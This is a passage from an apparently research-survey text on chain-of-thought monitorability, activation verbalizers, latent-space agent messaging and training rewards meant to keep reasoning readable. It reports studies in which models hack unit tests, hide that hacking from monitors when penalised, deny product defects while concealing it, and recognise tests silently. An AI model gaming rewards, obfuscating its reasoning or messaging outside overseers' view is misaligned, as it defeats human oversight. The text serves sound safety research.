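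"Faithful" here means only that the final answer is the same. A translation may justify the answer with a method the solver never used, so it can help someone check the answer without showing how the solver reached it. Because the solver is frozen, the verifier does not influence its original reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since training the chain of thought to be legible might also teach a model to hide its intentions.

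### Text for small models and text for people

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to judge, but this didn't happen with every size of verifier they tried. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and legibility was poor. One sample solution repeated phrases about introducing useful concepts and notation, then treated people's ages as sums of money. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but legibility was again poor. The researchers suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They also acknowledge they may not have found the best training settings for either size.

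The successful verifiers and the prover had learned from human writing, including mathematical derivations, and a small penalty kept the prover close to its starting point. These conditions probably helped the result hold for people too. The problems were easy and their solutions fairly standard, so the study provides little evidence about proofs or programs that take an expert hours to check.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well weaker models can use existing models' reasoning, without training any model for legibility. They gave a weak model the first part of a stronger model's chain of thought, had it finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer parts. They defined a chain of thought's transfer utility as the weak model's average accuracy across these lengths. The study covered 84,396 chains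 of thought from 12 openly available models.

More accurate models had somewhat lower transfer utility (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for transfer. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and ranked first for transfer, and DeepSeek-R1, which was about equally accurate, ranked third. Both wrote at length, and longer reasoning generally transferred better. Given these two rankings, the abstract's claim that the highest-performing and most efficient models ranked lowest is too strong.

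Two small models from different developers produced similar rankings of whose reasoning was useful, with a correlation of 0.90. Transfer utility also predicted how well a small monitor could detect errors in mathematics. When the researchers inserted errors into solutions, transfer utility had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of the monitor's warnings that were correct, and 0.84 after controlling for length. For naturally occurring errors, controlling for length reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.48. For graduate-level science questions, no positive relationship remained, probably because the monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts.

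Roytburg and colleagues did not test people, and they caution that legibility to people may differ. Agreement between small models isn't strong evidence about people, because a long chain of thought that states every step may help a small model but exhaust a person with a time limit. Roytburg and colleagues also found almost no relationship between transfer utility and reward models' scores among correct solutions, so training against those reward models probably wouldn't improve transfer utility. The direct evidence that people benefit from text trained for a small verifier comes mainly from Kirchner and colleagues' study of school mathematics.

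### Describing activations in words

A reader can also have the task of recovering internal numbers from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this task to train models at Anthropic to describe other models' activations. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h from the model under study and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Their shared loss is

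L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer writes discrete text, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The weights of the model under study don't change, so neither reader affects what that model encodes.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.7 means the error is 30% of the error from that guess.

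This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. As in a signalling game, the writer and reader could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for departing too far from the initial writing style also helped keep the text readable.

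The reward favours whatever wording helps the reconstructor, which can include false statements about the right subject. For a passage about Korean royal history, a description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention, but the name indicated the subject. When the researchers deleted individual statements, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false but relevant ones damaged it more than removing unrelated ones. These were noisy averages, so the reconstructor can't reliably identify which statements are true.

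### Testing what the descriptions mean

To look for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes would destroy a code hidden in the exact wording or order. The fraction of variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing contradictions caused larger drops, but these edits also removed information.

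These tests can't rule out a code in which one subject stands for another, because a translation would preserve it. In a more direct test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related details, such as carrots to cheese. The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

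Since the word "mouse" was in the edited description, the edit might just have made that word more likely. In another test, the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. An edit in a random direction had less effect. This test is better evidence that the words in the description had their ordinary meaning. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small details, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

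The descriptions also revealed information that the model hadn't written down. On 10 of 16 sets of test tasks, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description indicating that the model recognised a test, compared with 4% of transcripts of ordinary coding work. On 7 of those 10 sets, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, as it should if the descriptions reflect what the model represents.

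In an auditing exercise, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide this. Agents with access to the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations could find the cause without seeing the model's training data. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained some information about the flaws, and its descriptions may have reflected this information as well as the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn more generally that a verbalizer's descriptions can include inferences that go beyond what an activation contains.

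They also report that false statements remained common throughout training and that the writing got worse. The researchers therefore rely more on broad themes than on details, and more on statements that recur across neighbouring tokens. The decline in writing may come partly from using the logarithm of the error in the reward. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed learning but gave clearer text at the same reconstruction quality.

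The computation required is another limit. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Agents that write to each other

Agents trained to work together can also move away from ordinary language. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lee, Cho and Kiela took agents that communicated in human language and trained them to succeed at a task. The messages remained useful to the agents but became less like human language, unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning. If communication is penalised, training favours only the distinctions that the other agent needs, and a person overseeing the agents may need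 others.

Agents can develop their own languages even when they have no incentive to hide anything. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents based on large language models developed languages that did not closely resemble English in a fully cooperative task. Only sufficiently strong models could develop such a language, but weaker ones could learn it from them. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting models to develop their own variants of language for describing images could be enough to produce variants that may be more efficient than ordinary language.

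### Agents that send hidden states

Agents can also send each other activations instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) puts a token at about 15 bits and one hidden state, the list of activations at a single token, at about 40,000. The larger figure is the capacity of the message, roughly the space needed to store 2,500 numbers at 16 bits each, and the receiver may be able to use only a small part of it.

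Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, measured the effect on performance. In their system, Interlat, one model writes a plan and another, the actor, carries out the task. Instead of the plan's words, the actor receives the last-layer hidden states that the first model computed while writing. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, for two different actor models.

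| What the actor had | Qwen2.5-7B, familiar tasks | Qwen2.5-7B, new tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, familiar tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| The written plan instead | 64.3% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 58.4% |
| Hidden states from another task | 61.4% | 61.9% | 65.0% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuning on full written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% | 69.4% | 70.8% |

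Hidden states did clearly better than the written plan, but on new tasks they had almost no advantage over a model fine-tuned on full written plans. On MATH, a set of competition problems, that fine-tuned model scored higher than Interlat overall (38.4% against 36.9%) but slightly lower on the hardest problems.

Replacing the message with hidden states from another task helps show how much of the gain came from the message's content. On new tasks, the correct message raised the Llama model's score by 12.5 points compared with no message, while an unrelated message raised it by 5.0. The correct message raised the Qwen model's score by 3.2 points, and an unrelated message lowered it slightly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an audit that made the same kind of comparison and found that these effects can change sign between models of different sizes. An improvement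 in task performance therefore doesn't show what a hidden message conveys.

In Interlat, part of the actor's training loss rewarded it for responding differently to correct and unrelated messages. Some of the gap Interlat found between the two kinds of message may therefore reflect this objective rather than useful content.

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, found a larger effect when neither agent had all the necessary information. They used diffusion language models, which produce an answer by repeatedly revising it. Each agent received one of two facts needed to answer a science question, and the sender compressed its internal state into a message of four vectors. Accuracy was 80.8% with the correct message and 46.8% with a message from another question. The receiver clearly used the content, but a wrong message can also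 mislead it, so the 34-point difference may overstate the gain over no message.

Du and colleagues also trained a model to compress its messages to as few as eight vectors, which made communication up to 24 times faster while keeping performance competitive. They froze the actor and passed its gradient back to the sender, so the sender learned to produce whatever vectors that actor could use.

This compression also removed the text that a person could inspect. In the original version, the sender writes a plan that people can read, although the hidden states may contain more than the plan does. The compressed version produces its vectors without writing any text. *Beyond tokens* describes a common compromise in which agents use language for final answers and justifications but hidden states for messages to each other. People can then read the output but not the exchanges that led to it.

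A verbalizer like Anthropic's might be able to describe such messages, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not train theirs to do this. Describing an eight-vector message would take about 4,000 tokens, at about 500 per vector, so overseers would probably have to check only a sample of messages or lose much of the gain in speed.

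## Monitors that read the chain of thought during training

A reasoning model normally writes its chain of thought for its own use. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes reinforcement learning as, in effect, a search for the reasoning that most helps the model reach a high-reward answer. A monitor uses the same text for another purpose, such as predicting whether the answer will be a reward hack. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares this to reusing a representation that a network learned for a different task. The monitor can succeed only if the text happens to contain the information it needs in a form it can extract.

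Training on the task alone sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that training with verifiable rewards could do this, but the gains depended strongly on the data, and very hard problems brought almost no improvement. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewards based only on the answer can also make reasoning less revealing. A developer who wants a more dependable result can include the monitor's task in training, but the outcome then depends greatly on what the reward measures.

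### When the monitor's verdict becomes a penalty

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI began with a monitor whose output did not affect the reward. It monitored one of the company's most advanced models during training on coding tasks that required changing a program so that all its unit tests passed. Two hacks, exiting before all the tests had run and skipping tests, spread to nearly every task. Both left recognisable traces in the code, so the researchers could find them later with a text search and calculate the monitor's recall, the share of hacks it caught.

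The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it monitored. Given only the model's actions and outputs, it detected 40% of the early exits and 80% of the skipped tests, or 60% overall. Given the chain of thought as well, it detected 93% and 97%, or 95% overall.

For the penalty experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model that could easily cheat by editing the unit tests, although the prompt prohibited this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The monitor read only the chain of thought. Without a penalty, the model cheated more as training went on, and by the halfway point the monitor was catching almost every case.

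The researchers then changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. This model solved more problems honestly than the unpenalised one and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of those cases.

To compare the two models at different stages of training, Baker and colleagues drew up to 32 answers to each problem and kept the first that the monitor accepted. The penalty helped early in training, when the penalised model's accepted answers included more genuine solutions than the unpenalised model's and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted answers began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised model's rate stayed low. A developer would want to stop training before that rise, but the researchers could see it only because they had a test for cheating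 that didn't depend on the monitor. Developers usually lack such a test.

A simple calculation helps explain the fall in recall. Suppose that 30 of 100 attempts are genuine solutions, 60 are hacks and 10 fail the tests, and that the monitor catches 95% of the hacks and never flags anything else. Discarding the flagged attempts leaves 30 genuine solutions and 3 hacks. Hacks are then 9% of the successful attempts, but the monitor's recall on them is zero because they are the ones it missed. Reinforcement learning, unlike filtering, continues past this point, and because a hack that the monitor misses earns the same reward as a genuine solution, training can increase whichever is easier to learn.

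These hacks were simple, and a monitor that also saw the model's actions would have been much more likely to catch them. Baker and colleagues suggest that more complex hacks may be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. Their result therefore doesn't show that a penalty would have the same effect on every kind of misbehaviour.

A fall in a monitor's recall, like a low probe score, can mean that the text no longer contains the information or that that particular monitor cannot extract it.

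### How much a monitor can gain from reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express these two possibilities mathematically. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the answer and Y the property of interest, such as whether the answer is a hack. They assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the answer. They then compare an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. The gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning, δ, satisfies

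0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning adds about the property when the prompt is already known. It is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The proof considers an ideal monitor, which picks the most probable label and is right with that label's probability. Reading the reasoning changes the probabilities of the labels, and the highest one can't rise by more than the sum of the absolute changes. Pinsker's inequality limits this sum to √(2 KL), where KL is the divergence between the probabilities with and without the reasoning. The average of KL over prompts and reasoning texts is I(Y; Z | X), and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so reading the reasoning raises the monitor's average accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

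Suppose half the answers to a prompt are hacks, and the reasoning leaves an ideal monitor 60% sure that a given answer is a hack or 60% sure that it isn't. The reasoning then carries about 0.02 nats of information about whether the answer is a hack, so the bound on the monitor's gain in accuracy is 0.20. The actual gain is 0.10, from 50% to 60%. The bound is loose because it covers the total change in probability across all labels, and a single label can account for at most half of that, since any rise in its probability is matched by an equal fall among the others.

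Reasoning that predicts the answer doesn't necessarily help the monitor. The information it carries about the answer splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

Only the part about Y is useful for this monitoring task. For example, the reasoning might show which algorithm a program will use but not whether the program works only on the visible tests.

A real monitor can also fall short of the ideal one. In effect, it has to predict which answer will follow from the reasoning and then judge whether that answer has the property. Let π be the model's actual distribution of answers and q the monitor's prediction of it, and let g be the correct judgment of an answer and v the monitor's. The loss of accuracy is at most √(2ε), where ε is the average KL divergence between the ideal monitor's verdicts and the real one's. (Rita and colleagues' co-adaptation term is likewise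 an average KL divergence, between an ideal listener and the actual one.) Anwar and colleagues prove that

ε ≤ E[KL(π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z))] + E[KL(g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O))]

They call the first average the information gap. It is large when the monitor wrongly infers what answer the reasoning leads to. The second is the elicitation error, which is large when the monitor would misjudge the answer even if it were given the exact answer.

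Training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and answers can reduce the information gap. Using a copy of the model as the monitor makes the gap zero by definition, but Baker and colleagues warn that developers would then have to rule out collusion between the copies. Using a more capable monitor, or giving the monitor more time to reason, can reduce the elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the larger problem with current models.

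### Training with and without a monitor's reward

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen models with 7 billion weights on three tasks with flawed rewards. In MBPP, a set of short programming problems, a program earned the reward by passing two visible tests, and a hidden third test identified programs that worked only on those two. In BigMath, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the prompt hinted that negative answers would score well. In the Lean4 task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. It earned the reward whenever its translation compiled, even if the statement was meaningless. Another language model separately judged whether the meaning was right.

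A separate 7-billion-parameter model monitored the reasoning. Some runs used only the task reward. Others added a reward when the monitor detected no hacking, and a third group used both of these plus a reward for informative reasoning. The table shows the results at the end of training.

| Task and reward | Hacks | Genuine successes | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, task reward only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
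| MBPP, monitor reward added | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| MBPP, monitor and informativeness rewards added | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% |
| BigMath, task reward only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% |
| BigMath, monitor reward added | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| BigMath, monitor and informativeness rewards added | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% |
| Lean4, task reward only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Lean4, monitor reward added | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
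| Lean4, monitor and informativeness rewards added | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% |

The accuracy figures depend heavily on how often the model hacks. With only the task reward on MBPP, a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right 95.7% of the time, so 92.5% is not evidence that the reasoning was informative. The low figures for BigMath and Lean4 are more revealing, because the monitor missed most of the hacks there even though the reward did not depend on the reasoning. In Baker and colleagues' experiment without a penalty, by contrast, recall had risen to almost 100%. This may be because editing a program's tests takes more planning than writing a negative number or a trivial statement.

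With the monitor reward, the monitor's accuracy on all three tasks was close to what it would have scored by clearing every attempt (28.0%, 3.1% and 1.6%). This outcome is common but not certain. On BigMath, with a different monitor whose prompt described the flaw in the verifier, two of three runs had little hacking and high monitor accuracy. In the third, the model hacked on nearly every problem and the monitor's accuracy collapsed.

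The informativeness reward greatly reduced hacking and raised the number of genuine successes. These results are stronger evidence than the monitor's accuracy, which was 51% on Lean4. A monitor that cleared everything there would have been right 74% of the time.

Reasoning that looks clear and complete can still mislead. A language-model judge gave the reasoning at least 3.9 out of 4 for legibility under every reward. On BigMath, adding the monitor reward raised the judge's completeness score from 2.1 to 3.3, while the monitor's accuracy fell to 6.4%. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, but length doesn't guarantee this. On MBPP, the models trained with the task and monitor rewards produced the longest reasoning.

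### Why the rewards led to different behaviour

The informativeness reward compares several attempts at the same prompt. For answer o_i and its reasoning z_i, it estimates

Î_i = log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log[(1/K) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k)]

where K is the number of attempts, 16 in these experiments. Suppose there are only four attempts, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83 nats. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the estimate would be zero. The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the answer and cap the resulting reward. Calculating it requires no monitor and no labels for hacks, because the model's own probabilities measure how well the reasoning predicts the answer.

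Anwar and colleagues also tested a reward for the monitor's accuracy, which does require labels. It added 1 when the monitor's verdict was correct and subtracted 1 when it was wrong. On MBPP, the task reward was 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and the monitor reward was +1 for a cleared attempt and −1 for a flagged one. The possible totals are:

| Attempt and verdict | Task reward | Task and monitor rewards | Accuracy reward added |
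|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution, cleared | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Honest attempt that fails the tests, cleared | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hack, flagged | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hack, cleared | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With only the task and monitor rewards, a hack that the monitor doesn't flag earns as much as a genuine solution and more than an honest failure. With the accuracy reward added, even an honest failure earns more than a hack, whether or not the monitor flags it. As a result, hacking on MBPP fell to 5.5%.

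The informativeness reward added at most 0.5 on MBPP, and a hack that the monitor cleared could earn it too. It probably helped because the monitor mainly cleared reasoning that described a real attempt, and such reasoning predicts a genuine solution better than a hack. If so, the monitor's reward favoured honest-looking reasoning, and the informativeness reward tied the answer to that reasoning.

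The extra reward lowered accuracy somewhat. On BigMath, the model answered correctly 19.0% of the time, compared with 23.6% for a model trained with a verifier that accepted only correct answers.

### Informative reasoning without a monitor

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, which appeared in October 2026, applies the informativeness reward as a separate stage after other training, without a task reward or a monitor. The stage would add to developers' existing practice of protecting reasoning from direct training pressure. Its objective is

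maximise R_MI subject to D_χ²(π(O | X, Z) ‖ π_ref(O | X, Z)) ≤ ε

R_MI averages the informativeness reward over the least informative three-quarters of attempts, so training can't raise it just by improving reasoning that is already informative. π_ref is the model before this stage. D_χ² measures how far the distribution of answers after a given chain of thought has moved from π_ref's, and ε is the most movement the developer allows. The informativeness reward updates only the reasoning tokens, and the penalty for exceeding ε updates only the answer tokens.

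The constraint is there because mutual information doesn't depend on what words mean. Suppose there are two kinds of reasoning, one that describes a hack and one that describes a genuine solution, and half of all answers are hacks. The reasoning carries one bit about the answer whether the answer always matches it or always does the opposite. Both arrangements have the same overall share of hacks, so keeping that share fixed wouldn't rule out the second. Keeping the answers that follow each particular text close to the original discourages giving existing reasoning a new meaning.

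The model can still change which reasoning it writes, so its behaviour can change as well. *Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes two ways for a model that hacks without saying so to become easier to monitor. In revelation, the model keeps hacking but its reasoning now describes the hack. In replacement, it writes genuine reasoning followed by a genuine solution. Neither scores higher under the objective, so the outcome depends on what the original model can already do and how easily training can find that behaviour.

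The researchers tested the method on an MBPP model trained with task and monitor rewards. A monitor almost never caught this model's hacks. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of hack-free attempts that the monitor flagged.

| Model | Hacks | Genuine successes | Recall on hacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informativeness without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
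| Informativeness with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Most attempts failed the tests without the constraint, and results varied widely between runs. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining hacks when the constraint was applied, but missed hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. If the monitor's recall had stayed at 1.4%, the drop in hacking alone would have reduced that share to about 26%, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

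A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers had the original model write programs from the constrained model's reasoning, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% from its own reasoning. The constrained model solved 48.2% from the same reasoning that it had supplied to the original model. The extra stage therefore changed the reasoning the model wrote far more than how it used a given piece of reasoning.

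The evidence for revelation is clearer in a customer-service task. Following a method from Haskins and colleagues, the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on documents that led it to deny known product defects, and then on documents about a monitor that looked for concealment. The model's reasoning had become less revealing, although no reward had penalised it. Before the extra stage, the model denied 55.6% of known defects, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Afterwards, the model denied 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1%. In scenarios that produced denials both before and after, the share caught rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so the gain wasn't just due to harder cases disappearing. The rate of denial varied widely between runs.

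The method also recovered some of the information lost when developers train models to reason more briefly. The researchers rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for correct answers and penalised long ones, which lowered a judge's rating of its reasoning on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra stage recovered 56% of this loss while preserving 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME competition problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. These ratings measure how legible and complete the reasoning is, not how well it reveals misbehaviour, and the BigMath results show that the two can diverge.

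Models with no deliberately induced problem also improved. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the researchers tested how well a monitor could predict from part of the reasoning whether the final response would be safe. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% for the better of two monitors. The researchers leave open whether such gains would survive further training, including renewed training against a monitor.

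### Rewarding accurate disclosure

A reward for the monitor's accuracy requires someone to know which answers involve the behaviour in question. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, obtain this information by adding the influence themselves. They write pairs of prompts that are identical except that one adds a relevant fact, a suggested answer, pressure to do badly on a test or an incentive to deceive. A language model checks whether the final answer matches the outcome that the addition was meant to produce. In a separate call, it checks whether the reasoning cites the addition as a reason and commits to that outcome. The reward depends on both checks:

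| Final answer | Reasoning cites the addition and commits to the outcome | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the targeted outcome | +4 | −2 |
| Does not match it | −2 | 0 |

Unlike a penalty for suspicious reasoning, this reward is highest when the model does what the addition encourages and says so. If the addition is an incentive to deceive, the reward can therefore favor deception. A model that follows the incentive and discloses its influence with probability d earns 6d − 2 on average, while one that ignores it earns zero. Deceiving earns more than staying honest once d exceeds one-third, so a developer would need another reward to discourage the deception itself.

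Measuring the results raises a further difficulty, because the model might have given the same answer without the addition. Fu and colleagues define causal recall as the monitor's recall on outcomes that would not have occurred without it. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the targeted outcome with and without the addition, let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, and let T be the share of the outcomes with the addition that the monitor attributes to it. If p₁ is greater than p₀, causal recall lies between

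max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) and min(1, T/R)

Suppose the outcome occurs in 80 of 100 attempts with the addition and 20 of 100 without it, and the monitor flags 48 of the 80. The addition must have caused at least 60 of the 80 outcomes. If it caused exactly 60 and all 48 flagged cases are among them, causal recall is 48/60, or 80%. If the 48 flagged cases instead include all 20 of the other outcomes, the monitor caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%. More samples would not narrow this range, because each attempt shows what happened under only one of the two prompts.

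The sensitivity measure that Guan and colleagues proposed is the upper bound, so it can overstate how often a monitor detects an influence that mattered. Researchers at OpenAI independently published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

Fu and colleagues multiply each bound by the share of attempts without the targeted outcome that the monitor correctly clears, then scale the result from 0 to 100. They tested three models, each with three monitors and three training methods. One method was reinforcement learning. In the other two, they gave a copy of the original model extra instructions to explain the addition's role, then trained the model on either the copy's answers or its token probabilities. The upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations of model, monitor and method, and the lower-bound score rose in 26.

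The gains varied greatly. With reinforcement learning and GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, Mistral Small's upper-bound score rose from 45.8 to 76.3 and its lower-bound score from 36.6 to 61.6. With the same monitor, both scores for Qwen3.5-9B rose by less than one point. On one task, another Qwen model's upper-bound score rose by 12.5 points while its lower-bound score fell by 6.2.

None of the three monitors had supplied the training rewards, so the improvement didn't depend on the quirks of a single monitor. The researchers did not test whether models would still disclose an influence when prompted to conceal it.

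### What each objective requires and can miss

Penalizing what the monitor flags is the easiest objective to apply, because it requires only the monitor. It is also the most likely to make the monitor useless, because a missed hack counts as a success. Rewarding accuracy removes that incentive but requires labels, and a developer who can identify hacks reliably could also stop rewarding them. On MBPP, a task reward that included the hidden test reduced hacking to 7.0% and gave a monitor accuracy of 92.1%, almost as good as the results with the accuracy reward. Disclosure training is most useful when researchers can create labelled examples and the habit of disclosing carries over to influences they didn't create.

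Rewarding informativeness has the widest potential use because it needs neither labels nor a monitor. But a model could earn this reward just by repeating the answer in its reasoning, which would give a monitor no information beyond the answer itself. On Lean4, 53% of the chains of thought from models trained with the informativeness reward contained the complete final answer, compared with none from models trained with a correct reward. Many of these copies appear to be drafts, which the models sometimes revised. Removing the copied text barely changed the monitor's accuracy, which was already low.

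Copying became more common when the prompt described the reward. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with three prompts. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its chains of thought stated the answer at least twice. When the model was told in the prompt that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55.1% did. The informativeness estimate rose by about a quarter, from 0.051 to 0.064, though the researchers consider the effect on it small. The judge's rating for completeness fell from 3.81 to 3.52.

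A more serious problem is that the reward measures how informative the text is to the model that wrote it. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-weight model for solving equations and also for reasoning that led a monitor to predict a wrong answer. The monitor rejected almost all of the reasoning, yet the model solved about 60% of the equations. They then added the informativeness reward in five runs. In one, the monitor became accurate again and the model solved nearly every equation. Three had intermediate results. In the fifth, which used a different monitor prompt, the informativeness estimate was the highest of all, but the monitor still rejected most of the reasoning and the model solved few equations.

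One remedy would be to calculate informativeness from another model's probabilities, so that reasoning is rewarded only if an independent reader can predict the answer from it. Anwar and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it. The constraint in *Monitorability Is Trainable* offers partial protection by penalizing new private meanings. But it measures change from the model's starting point, so if the model already uses words in a way only it can interpret, the constraint helps preserve that usage.

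## Monitors that read activations during training

A monitor can also read a model's activations, which may contain signs of a hack even when the model's text does not. But if the monitor's output affects the reward, training can change the activations as well as the text. Researchers ran into an earlier version of this problem when they tried to stop networks from using attributes such as race or gender.

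### Removing an attribute from a representation

A common method was to train a classifier, called the adversary, to predict the attribute, and to train an encoder with the classifier's gradient reversed. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the network layer that reverses the gradient.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes a demographic attribute from an encoder's representations. Their encoder learned to classify tweets by sentiment while an adversary tried to predict each author's race, which the dataset's makers had estimated partly from dialect. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the adversary's design on the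 same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets from outside the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

They repeated the test with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy. The adversary's own accuracy stayed close to 50% in every case.

| Task and attribute | Encoder trained without an adversary | Encoder trained with one |
|---|---|---|
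| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but far less than the adversary's failure suggested. Xu and colleagues had found that classifiers of a different kind from the adversary could recover a hidden attribute, but here the new classifier was of the same kind. It may have done better because it trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary had to keep up with a changing one. That may not fully explain the gap, since periodically resetting the adversary didn't help. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder couldn't learn its main task.

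Later work on concept erasure looked for guarantees. *LEACE* (2023) edits a model's activations so that no linear reader can predict a chosen attribute from them. The proof uses the fact that a linear reader's average prediction for a class equals its prediction for the class's average activation. With the convex losses normally used to train classifiers, the reader's average loss for a class can't be lower than the loss of that average prediction. If every class has the same average activation, the reader therefore does no better than one that ignores the activations. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible edit:

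r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

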